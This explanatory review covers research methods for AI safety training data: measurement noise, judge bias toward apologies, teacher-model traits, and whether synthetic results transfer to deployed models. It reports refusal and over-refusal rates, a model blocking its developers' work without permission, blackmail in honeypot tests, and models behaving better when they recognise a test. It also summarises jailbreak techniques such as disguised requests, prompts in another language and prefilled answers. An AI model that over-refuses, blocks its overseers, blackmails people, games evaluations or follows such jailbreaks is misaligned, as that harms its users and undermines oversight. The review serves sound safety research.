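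Replay increases over-refusal. In the maths runs with 10% harmful data, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts on three over-refusal tests, compared with 3.0% for the model that preserved its internal states. The stored examples were all harmful prompts with refusals, although half of the original safety data was harmless look-alikes with answers. Replaying some of these look-alikes too might reduce over-refusal, as harmless counterparts did in Jiang and colleagues' training mixes.

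## How can a study tell an effect of the data from noise or a confound?

Replaying safety examples cut attack success in Alssum and colleagues' maths experiment from 66.0% to 0.5%, a change far too large to be due to chance. Many other conclusions about safety data depend on gaps of a few points between two models, each trained once. A gap that small can appear even if the data had no effect, either by chance or because the models differed in some other way or the test scored them differently.

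### What the experiment estimates

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change in training as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

Here ψ is the training recipe, which includes the base model, the rest of the data and all the settings. The change under study is a, such as removing the apology from every refusal, and ∅ means no change. The outcome y is one measure on one test. E is the average over random variation, because the same recipe doesn't always give the same score. König and colleagues count the random seed as part of the recipe, but a study of data normally needs to average over seeds as well.

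In Kim and Kim's study, for example, a was removing the refusal statement, y was the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model complied with, and ψ was Llama-3.1-8B trained on 1,024 general and 256 safety examples. The estimated effect was 71% − 39%, or 32 percentage points. This estimate applies to that recipe, and effects can change with the recipe. Removing the explanation instead had opposite effects on compliance when the model was trained on 256 safety examples and when it was trained on 2,048.

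A feature can affect a behaviour without being its only cause. *Rewriting History* (2025), which describes a method for editing pretraining documents and retraining on them, notes that this is true of its own definition of a causal effect. So finding that explanations reduce over-refusal doesn't rule out other ways to reduce it.

### Chance in the test

Imagine that one model gives harmful answers to 6 of 50 test prompts and another to 8. Their attack success rates are 12% and 16%, so the second dataset seems to have raised attack success by a third. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, is

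√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

which is 6.9 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −10 to +18 points. The second dataset could have made the model considerably safer or much less safe.

When both models answer the same prompts, as they usually do, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. If both models fail on 5 prompts, and only the first fails on another 1 and only the second on another 3, the standard error falls to 4.0 points and the interval narrows to about −4 to +12, which still includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, a study with these rates would need about 1,180 prompts without this pairing and about 390 with it.

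These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but jailbreak tests often repeat one harmful request in many templates. If a model refuses the request in one template, it will probably refuse it in others, so 50 requests in 20 templates each provide less information than 1,000 separate requests. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error a third of its correct size on one reading test.

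A model can also respond differently when it gets the same prompt twice. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, at four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent and partly because graphics processors don't always round numbers in the same way.

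Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this kind of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in comparisons between two models this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so the extra answers are worth collecting. Wang's main examples were maths and coding tests, but Larsen's results suggest that safety tests would benefit too.

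Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a lower-compute way to reduce noise, unless users will run the model that way. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 40% of the time at normal temperature might never get one at temperature 0, while a prompt that gets one 60% of the time might always do so. The scores become more repeatable but measure a different behaviour and exaggerate the difference between the two prompts.

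### Chance in training

Testing a model on more prompts, or collecting more answers, can't remove the noise that comes from training. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated every fine-tuning run five times with different seeds, saved 150 checkpoints, and tested each one on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 answers.

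Temperature had a smaller effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested one model at each temperature could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The main finding, that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made both models substantially more harmful, was much more secure because it held for every seed.

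With the same prompts for every model, the variance of a measured effect is roughly

2σ²/r + v/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between training runs, r is the number of runs on each dataset, v is the variance of the difference on individual prompts and n is the number of prompts. If σ is 3 points and each dataset gets one run, the 95% interval can't be narrower than about ±8 points, even with a million prompts. Five runs on each dataset bring that limit down to about ±4.

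The size of σ varies between kinds of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not a safety study, recommends repeating one recipe with only the seed changed to find the "noise floor" below which differences can't be distinguished from noise. In that study, the variation between runs was about twice the error from testing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports much steadier results from synthetic document training, with similar scores across five repeats of one setting, each using a new sample of documents. This check makes the paper's reliance on single runs elsewhere easier to defend, but it covered only one setting and an earlier version of the method.

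### Chance in pretraining

Studies that vary the pretraining data have a further problem, because each pretraining run leaves the model with its own weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice with different seeds, then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse about 3,200 disguised harmful prompts.

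The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the individual pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. When Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the order by six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The standard error of a dataset's estimated average was 3.44 points with one model and 1.99 points with three base models.

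Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each of their pretraining mixes. The benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI is far larger than the error this could introduce. But after chat training, the model that had seen documents about badly behaved AI scored 27%, against 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. If errors were as large as in Chang and colleagues' study, the 95% interval for that 8-point difference would be about ±9.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different tests and models of different sizes.

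Overall attack success rates were more stable than results for individual jailbreak templates. The most effective of 91 templates was the same in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in safety-training seed, but in 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining run. A claim that a dataset protects against role-play but not against fake research requests therefore needs more repeats than a claim about average attack success.

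Using the same seed for both datasets doesn't remove the noise between training runs. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and small differences in computation made the runs diverge. Across prompts, the failure rates of models from these repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models built on the same base model.

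Most studies of safety data start every copy from the same base model, so differences between pretraining runs can't create a false gap between the copies. But the effect may not hold for other base models. So once researchers know roughly how much results vary between seeds, repeating the comparison on a second base model is more informative than adding another seed on the first.

### A broken model can look unsafe, or safe

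Even a repeatable change in a safety score may have little to do with safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. After this training, a Qwen model with four billion parameters seemed much less safe. The classifier Llama Guard 3 rated 48.7% of its responses to harmful requests as harmful, up from 27.0% before.

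Many of the responses turned out to be single letters when the researchers read them. The model had learned to answer everything as if it were a science quiz, and Llama Guard rated many of these letters as unsafe. A single letter can't help anyone make a weapon, so the score had risen because the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

A loss of ability can also make a model look safer. In this invented example, two models each respond to 100 harmful requests:

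| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 40 | 20 |
| Refusal | 60 | 20 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 60 |

Model B has half the attack success rate of model A, but among responses that make sense, 50% of B's are harmful, compared with 40% of A's. If a keyword list counted every response without an apology as a successful attack, B's rate would be 80%. A study can avoid choosing between these misleading numbers by reporting the shares of harmful, harmless and incoherent responses.

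Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, as calculated by a separate language model. High perplexity means the text is unlike ordinary writing. Perplexity reveals stray letters and broken sentences, but not a model that answers every request with the same fluent apology, so a study also needs to test for over-refusal and ordinary usefulness.

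The choice of safety test can also reverse the result. After training on school maths, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. If researchers choose their main test after seeing such results, they can report either conclusion. Chang and colleagues avoided this by writing down their predictions, and how they would interpret the results, before each experiment.

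### When the judge reacts to the apology

Automatic judges make mistakes, and the damage depends on whether they make the same mistakes for both models. If t is the true share of harmful responses, the judge will report

s·t + f·(1 − t),

where s is the share of harmful responses that it catches and f is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. When s and f are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). It is too small, but it points in the right direction. When the training data changes s or f, the judge can produce a difference between two equally safe models.

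Studies of refusal wording are especially likely to have this problem. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful responses and changed nothing else. WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, labeled 67.4% of the original responses in one test set harmful. When the responses opened with "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", 37.7% of the whole set changed from harmful to unharmful. Three neutral sentences, including one saying Paris is the capital of France, together changed the label of only 0.7%.

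WildGuard would therefore catch only about 30% of harmful responses that begin with this apology. If 20% of the responses from each of two models were harmful, but only one model had learned to apologise before complying, the attack success rate measured with WildGuard would be 13.5% for the model that doesn't apologise and 5.9% for the one that does, ignoring false alarms.

In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe responses were much less affected by the refusal sentences, which changed at most 5.6% of their labels, hardly more than the neutral sentences did. Researchers can check their own judge the same way by adding a refusal to every model's harmful responses, or by deleting the opening refusal, and then scoring the responses again.

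A second judge helps if it doesn't share the first one's bias. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, but for one Llama model, 32% of prompts had unstable labels with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

Chang and colleagues labelled 1,200 responses as refusals or non-refusals by hand, without knowing which model had written each one or how the judge, WildGuard, had labelled it. WildGuard had missed many refusals of disguised prompts, and their audit corrected the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Their main comparison still held on the hand-labelled responses. Models with the same base model agreed more closely about which prompts they refused than models with different base models. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's.

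### What a teacher model leaves behind

Teacher models generated most of the data in these studies, and a teacher can pass on more than the feature the researchers wanted to vary. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a teacher passed behavioural traits to another model through unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers, when both came from the same base model. Later work found that a teacher told to express a trait could also pass it to models from other families, even after another model had paraphrased the whole dataset.

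Dixit tested whether something similar happens with AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of agents completing tasks with software tools. In one version, the instructions asked for harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's program to free up resources. Dixit had Gemini remove those steps to make a second version, and write a third that was harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each version and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a fictional company.

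| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Gemini, with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| Gemini, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini, harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Claude, harmless from the start | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, an existing public dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. If Dixit had trained only on the first two versions, the result could have meant that any fine-tuning on tool use causes leaks. But training on harmless records produced fewer leaks, and training on the public dataset produced fewer still, so fine-tuning on tool use is at most part of the explanation.

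Dixit concludes that harmful intent spreads through the whole record as it is written, but more ordinary differences left after filtering could also explain the result. The filter removed routine checks of permissions and resources along with the harmful steps, so the filtered records used a noticeably different mix of tools. Its instructions also left each record's system prompt unchanged, so the prompt's tool list probably still included tools for monitoring other programs, which Gemini's instructions for the harmless version had not asked for. Renaming the tools, as Dixit suggests, and giving both versions the same tool list would show whether a hidden trait remains.

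The difference between Gemini and Claude as teachers is weaker evidence. Both teachers worked from the same tasks and instructions, but the intervals around 15.5% and 11.0% nearly overlap. Those intervals account for the randomness in 1,000 sampled responses, but not for the choice of test prompt or the variation between training runs.

Teacher traits matter for safety data because many recipes give the teacher a special instruction and delete it before training. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents. This instruction could have left useful traces throughout the responses, as the request for harmful steps may have done in Dixit's data. The benefit might therefore come from those traces rather than from the visible ethical reasoning.

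The most useful control is a factorial design in which two teacher models from different families each write both explanatory and bare refusals. If explanatory refusals work better than bare ones by a similar amount with either teacher, a trait of one teacher can't be the reason. Even a small set written by people would test whether the effect also occurs without a teacher model.

Fraser and colleagues used another control that works like a placebo. They had a Llama model answer the questions in two instruction datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on the datasets' original answers to the same questions. So most of the loss of safety came from content in the original answers that was new to the model, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

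### Features that change together

Changing one feature of a text nearly always changes others, so it may be impossible to vary one feature alone. Fraser and colleagues cut two instruction datasets to exactly 14,624 examples each, but the examples in one set were much longer, so models were trained on very different amounts of text. Because of this difference, fine-tuning an OpenAI model cost $37.95 on one set and $17.42 on the other.

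A researcher who compares 1,000 safety examples with 2,000 has a similar choice. If the model goes through each set once, the larger set also gives it twice as many training steps. If both models train for the same number of steps, the one with the smaller set trains on every example twice. Both designs are reasonable, but the first measures the total effect of collecting more data, while the second measures the benefit of new examples over repeated ones. The researcher has to state which effect the study measures.

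Length can also be a confound, since adding explanations to refusals makes them longer. A developer deciding whether to add explanations can use the total effect, including any effect of the extra length, but showing that models learn from the reasons themselves requires a control of equal length. Style can be a confound too if a language model rewrites only one of the two versions, because its phrasing habits will appear only in that version. The model should therefore rewrite both.

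Filtering can also leave two versions of a dataset with prompts of unequal difficulty, as it may have done with Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots. A simple fix is to drop a prompt from both sets if either version of its response fails the filter, though this wastes data.

### Familiar tests and recognised tests

A dataset can also improve a score because it resembles the test. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that shared sequences of eight tokens with the safety data, which removes copies but not paraphrases or new prompts from the same generator. Jiang and colleagues' human-written templates were a better check because they exposed a weakness that new prompts from the study's own process did not reveal.

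König and colleagues discuss this problem for ability tests, where newer models can score higher partly because their training data looks more like the tests. One response is to give every model some practice on the test's format before comparing them. If the gap in scores disappears, familiarity with the format probably explained it. But the comparison then measures how quickly a model adapts rather than how it behaves without practice, and with safety tests the practice could also teach the model to refuse.

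Recognising a test is a different problem, because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being evaluated. Suppose a model takes the unethical option in 20% of situations it treats as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of the test scenarios, its measured rate of unethical choices is 14.6%. Training on thousands of fictional dilemmas could raise recognition to 80%, and the measured rate would fall to 5.6% without any change in how the model treats real situations.

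In any study that trains on scenarios resembling its honeypots, a model could appear safer because it recognises the tests. Even if two models train on similar data, one dataset may make the tests easier to spot. Researchers can ask the models whether each scenario looks like a test and search their chains of thought for signs of suspicion, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also compare the models on scenarios that vary in realism. If the benefit shrinks as the scenarios become more realistic, recognition is a likely reason.

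### What a convincing study reports

- The base model, training recipe, changed feature and main measure, with the main measure chosen before the results are in.
- The number of examples, tokens and training steps in each version, and which of them the researchers held equal.
- Several training runs for each version, with every run's score, and preferably a second base model.
- The number of test prompts and of answers to each, with a 95% interval for the difference that allows for related prompts and for variation between runs.
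- Separate rates of harmful answers, refusals and nonsense, along with over-refusal and ordinary ability.
- The judge's error rates for each version, checked against human labels made without knowing which model wrote the response.
- The teacher model, its full instructions, what the filters removed, and a comparison with a second teacher or with text written by people.
- Results on at least one test that comes from a different source than the training data, and any signs that the models recognised it as a test.

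## Do results from synthetic data hold for real data and deployed models?

A well-run experiment shows that a feature of the training data mattered for the models in that experiment. Before a developer can count on the same effect in a product, the finding has to survive up to four changes of setting:

- **Artificial world to ordinary language.** Jain and colleagues' artificial model could refuse only by repeating one token, and a fixed rule decided which requests were unsafe. Real refusals vary, and people disagree about many real requests.
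- **Model-written prompts to real users.** People leave out context, change their minds halfway through a conversation and ask for things that no generated dataset contains.
- **Small models to large ones.** A large model may learn a general rule from examples that a small model only memorises.
- **One training stage to a full pipeline.** Later stages, especially reinforcement learning on practical tasks, can strengthen or undo what the safety examples taught.

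If a finding had an 80% chance of still holding after each change, independently of the others, it would have a 41% chance of holding after all four. Each direct test so far combines several of these changes, so when a finding no longer holds, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

### From an invented grammar to Llama

Jain and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their prompts paired a verb with an object, as in the artificial language. For example, "design" with "cycle" was safe, and "hijack" with "airplanes" was unsafe. They wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. They compared each model's pretrained version with Meta's chat version.

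Three findings reappeared. Activations for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat versions of both models, but not in the pretrained Llama 2. The difference between Llama 2's chat and pretrained weights lay largely in directions that the pretrained weights could not produce. Activations for unsafe prompts also moved further from the pretrained model's activation space than those for safe prompts did, and this gap grew in deeper layers.

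The finding about new directions is again weaker than it looks, because even a random change to the weights would lie mostly in new directions. The layer takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 11,008, so the pretrained weights can reach at most 37% of the output dimensions. In the artificial language, a control model trained on ordinary instructions showed that safety training added something beyond this effect, but the Llama comparison has no such control.

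Comparing the pretrained Llama 2 with the chat model also cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because the two differ in all of the chat model's instruction training. Jain and colleagues had to start from the pretrained model because Meta did not officially release a Llama 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. A pretrained model simply continues a text, so there is little reason to expect it to separate requests it would answer from requests it would decline. Some of the clustering could therefore come from learning to respond to requests at all. To settle this, researchers could train two copies of the pretrained model on the same general instructions and add refusals to only one copy's data.

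Disguises like those in the artificial language also worked on a real model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to design a bomb, but it complied when the prompt also asked for the history of bombs or the design of a cycle, and when the request was in Kannada. These single examples show that a real model has the same kinds of weakness, but not whether the disguise that worked best in the artificial language is also the most dangerous in practice.

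### Safety verdicts in real web text

After using their safety-reflection method on the fictional drugs of MedSafetyWorld, Li and colleagues applied it to models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared the model trained with safety verdicts to two others. One was a plain baseline with the same size, web text and fine-tuning data, including safety examples, but no verdicts. The other was SafeLM, a public model of the same size and design, whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining text as described in *Safety Pretraining*.

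The three models almost never gave harmful answers to direct requests, so differences between them appeared only under attack. The table shows the results relative to the plain baseline for an attack in which an algorithm added text to the prompt and optimised it to stop the model from refusing.

| Test prompts | What counts as a success | Plain baseline | With verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | No refusal phrase | 89.9% | 7.9% |
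| DirectHarm4 | Harmful according to a judge model | 21.2% | 2.9% |
| AdvBench | No refusal phrase | 33.9% | 3.4% |
| AdvBench | Harmful according to a judge model | 35.7% | 1.6% |

Protection was similarly strong when the attacker instead supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

The verdicts helped on every measure, but how much they helped depends heavily on the measure. On DirectHarm4, the benefit is 82 points if any response without a refusal counts as a successful attack, and 18 points if the response has to be harmful. Small models often reply to an attack with unrelated or broken text, which contains neither a refusal nor usable harmful content.

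SafeLM also did worse than the model with verdicts in every attack test. After further training on harmful examples, SafeLM and the plain baseline both gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the model with verdicts. SafeLM was less useful too. It satisfied the explicit instructions in 13.1% of prompts on one test, against 28.1% for the model with verdicts, and it refused to write an advertisement for nappies. But SafeLM was pretrained on six times as much text and fine-tuned differently, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

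Li and colleagues take SafeLM's weakness as support for their finding that models can learn unsafe behaviour from safe data. This support is weak, because harmful passages may have slipped past SafeLM's filter, or its fine-tuning may have taught refusal badly. The plain baseline doesn't test the finding either, since its web text may also have contained harmful passages. The finding still rests on results from the artificial world, where the researchers knew every sentence the model had read.

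Putting verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning gave the best protection for models trained on artificial data and for those trained on web text. Before any fine-tuning, the base model trained with verdicts also produced fewer harmful continuations on one test (2.9% against 9.9%), so the pretraining verdicts had an effect of their own. Verdicts in fine-tuning alone helped only the models trained on web text. A developer who had seen only the artificial result might have dropped the fine-tuning verdicts, which take the least computing power and give the largest benefit.

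Li and colleagues also trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Including verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning worked best at every size. However, models that had verdicts only in fine-tuning improved quickly at recognising unsafe text as their size increased, so the pretraining verdicts may add less in a much larger model. Even the largest of these models is much smaller than current commercial ones.

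Whether the protection would last in a deployed model depends on who controls the model. The 7.0% rate assumes that the company mixes about 30 of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and makes every response begin with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate after training on harmful examples was 79.5%. A company can enforce both measures if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not after people have downloaded the weights.

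### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in safety training that OpenAI tested in a setting much closer to a product, with real users' prompts and a full training pipeline. Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, and then to answer it fully or decline. Safe-completion training applies the safety policy to the response instead, teaching the model to help as much as it can without writing anything that breaks the policy.

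Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts to OpenAI's o3 for the same calculations about setting off a firework composition from a distance. The model answered the first in full because it read like a technical exercise, and flatly refused the second, which sounded more like a plan. GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, withheld the figures even when given the first prompt. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

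The supervised stage follows deliberative alignment, except that the examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response then earns the reward

r = h · s,

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful that is safe.

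In an invented example, a user asks for something dangerous. A full answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Multiplying h by s gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Adding them would give the dangerous answer 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would hardly distinguish the two. Multiplication removes the reward for dangerous help and gives only a small reward for refusing without helping.

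To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models similar to o4-mini. The two models had the same architecture, pretraining text, general training and amount of safety training, but one learned refusals and the other learned safe completions. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways. Automatic graders scored responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. People then rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each response.

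| Human ratings | Controlled pair: refusals | Controlled pair: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful than the other model's response | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Safe completions led on helpfulness by similar margins in both pairs, 23 points in the controlled pair and 24 in the released one. Safety did not fall in either pair, and ratings of "clearly unsafe" fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the released one. Yuan and colleagues describe the controlled models as matching in safety, but the 3-point rise in safety is probably more than chance in the test. The 95% interval is about ±2 points even if each of the 2,000 prompts counts only once. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the comparison involves only one model of each kind.

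On openly malicious prompts, the automatic graders rated GPT-5 Thinking safe 10 points more often than o3, but they rated the two controlled models about equally safe. Most of the gain from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking therefore probably came from differences other than safe completions. Without the controlled pair, readers could easily have credited safe completions with all of it.

Even comparing the controlled pair cannot separate the effect of the example responses from that of the reward, because both changed together. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to judge responses by whether they would make harm materially easier. Under the new policy, a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but detailed instructions are not. The automatic graders apply OpenAI's policies, so they could favour a model trained to write responses that fit those policies. The human reviewers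 used their own judgment, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

The result also differs from what Zhang, Loye and colleagues found in smaller models. Reasoning that wavered over the harmless part of a harmful request made those reasoning models easier to attack, and the revised instructions told the teacher model not to look for another way to help. OpenAI trained its models to look for one and saw no overall loss of safety. Its reinforcement learning penalised unsafe responses directly, while the smaller models only imitated examples. OpenAI also used test prompts from ordinary users, whereas the smaller models were tested with a program that kept rewriting prompts until one worked. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so refusing without offering other help is poor general advice for a full training pipeline.

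### Claude models since Opus 4.5

Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a deployed model, on artificial honeypots much like the blackmail evaluation, and that its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. However, in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Opus 4.5 never took the unethical option in these tests, although it had not trained on the honeypots. Anthropic had trained it with the methods from the experiments, including better advice data, documents about the constitution and more varied environments.

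The same pattern appeared in the controlled experiments, where honeypot data improved honeypot scores but not the results of a broader audit. That agreement makes both pieces of evidence more convincing. Still, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are different models, and Anthropic also improved other data, environments and rewards, so the study's methods may explain only part of the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, and say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work at other scales. They also warn that other companies may get different results because those companies use different base models and training systems.

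In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training methods generalize more widely than others, because the best method in a controlled comparison can still leave much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Opus 4.6, for example, had the improved training and still blocked its developers' work without permission in most runs of one fictional test.

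### Invented records of AI agents

Safety data for agents is especially likely to be synthetic, because real records of agents causing harm are scarce and often confidential. *ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) tested whether synthetic records can teach a model to judge real ones. Its generator plans a task and a risk, then simulates the user's request, the tool calls, the tools' output and the agent's replies. The study used 2,000 of these records to train Qwen3.5-4B as a safety evaluator, which judges whether the agent in a completed record behaved safely.

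The evaluator's accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark that they describe as containing real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. On 564 records, that is about 37 more correct verdicts, too many to explain by chance in the test alone. But they did not train another copy on the same number of real records, so the result can't show how much a developer loses by using synthetic records instead. Some of the gain could also come from practice with the task and its answer format. Like the guard models, the evaluator only had to recognise unsafe behaviour, not avoid it.

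A model's accuracy on one kind of record is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. GPT-5.2 was right on 90.8% of the records in R-Judge but only 69.0% of those in ATBench, the AgentDoG team's own benchmark of longer synthetic records. AgentDoG, a small guard model trained on agent records, fell from 91.8% to 64.0%. Its 1-point lead over GPT-5.2 on R-Judge could easily be chance, but it was clearly behind on ATBench.

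Three graduate students rated the realism of sampled records at an average of 4.09 out of 5. Of the four aspects they rated, the synthetic users' requests scored lowest, probably because a synthetic user tends to put all the background and conditions into a single message, while real users often send a short request and add the rest later. A model trained on these synthetic requests gets little practice at recognizing when a later message makes a task dangerous.

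### What the training data has to cover

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) gives a mathematical condition under which training on synthetic data must also work on real data. The proofs concern a classifier that chooses between two labels, which could be "answer" and "refuse". They assume that the right label for a given input is the same in synthetic and real data.

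The simplest version of the condition is that no kind of input is more than C times as common in real use as in the synthetic data. For any set of mistakes A,

P_real(A) ≤ C · P_synthetic(A).

Suppose 5% of a developer's synthetic prompts are disguised, but 25% of real ones are. If the prompts within each group are otherwise alike, C is 25 ÷ 5 = 5. A model that is wrong on 1% of the synthetic prompts is then wrong on at most 5% of real ones. It reaches 5% if all its mistakes are on disguised prompts, because it is then wrong on a fifth of those, and they make up a quarter of real prompts.

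If the synthetic data contains no disguised prompts, no finite C exists and the guarantee no longer holds. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model could then be almost perfect on the synthetic data and almost always wrong on the missing cases. More data of the same kind can't rule this out, because none of it includes those cases. Jiang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in language models, where even 60,000 plain safety examples gave little protection against disguised prompts.

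Making the synthetic data look more realistic doesn't solve the problem either. Two sets of inputs can be extremely close without overlapping at all, so a high realism rating, like the one for the agent records, doesn't guarantee coverage.

Odunlami and colleagues demonstrated the worst case by training a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images of big cats and bears, made with four image generators, and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on real ones, so a developer who tested it only on synthetic images would have missed the failure.

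Results transferred much better with ordinary training. Among 90 networks of different designs trained only on synthetic images, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images usually also made fewer on real ones. With the best of the four image generators, the error rate on synthetic images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on real images. This held even though another network could tell real images from synthetic ones almost perfectly. What networks learn from synthetic data evidently tends to apply to similar real data, although nothing in the data guarantees this.

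A second theorem gives a partial guarantee for cases missing from the synthetic data. It applies if neither the model's score nor the probability of the correct label changes abruptly between similar inputs. The model's extra error is then at most the probability that a real input lies too far from every synthetic input the model gets right.

This condition fits safety data poorly, because one word can change the right response. A model should explain how to kill a Python process but not how to kill a neighbour. An example from one side of such a boundary can mislead the model about prompts on the other, so the synthetic data has to include both sides. The assumption of fixed labels can also fail. When OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity, the right response to some prompts changed.

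### Direction, ranking or size?

The direction of an effect is the finding most likely to transfer. Safety verdicts at both training stages helped with both fictional drugs and web text, and safe completions made responses more helpful in both the controlled and the released pair of models. There were two exceptions. Verdicts in fine-tuning alone went from apparently useless to very useful, and OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI improved answers to questions similar to the documents but didn't improve behaviour on its agent tests. Both exceptions involved a large change in the later training or in the kind of test.

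Rankings of methods are less likely to carry over. Preference optimisation resisted disguised prompts better than supervised fine-tuning in the artificial language and in ordinary models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. But filtering beat rewriting in the experiments with fictional drugs and lost to it on web text, where the attacks measured something different. A ranking is worth trusting when the gap between the methods is large and the new tests measure the same kind of behaviour.

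Effect sizes from synthetic data should not be assumed to hold for real data or deployed models. In attacks that supplied an opening, verdicts at both stages cut the success rate to about a quarter of the filtered model's rate in the single-step artificial world, and to about a ninth of the plain baseline's rate on web text. On openly malicious prompts, safe completions made almost no difference to safety in OpenAI's controlled comparison of two models, but the released models differed by 10 points. To find out how much safer a change makes a product, a developer has to test the product on real prompts against a second model that differs only in that change.
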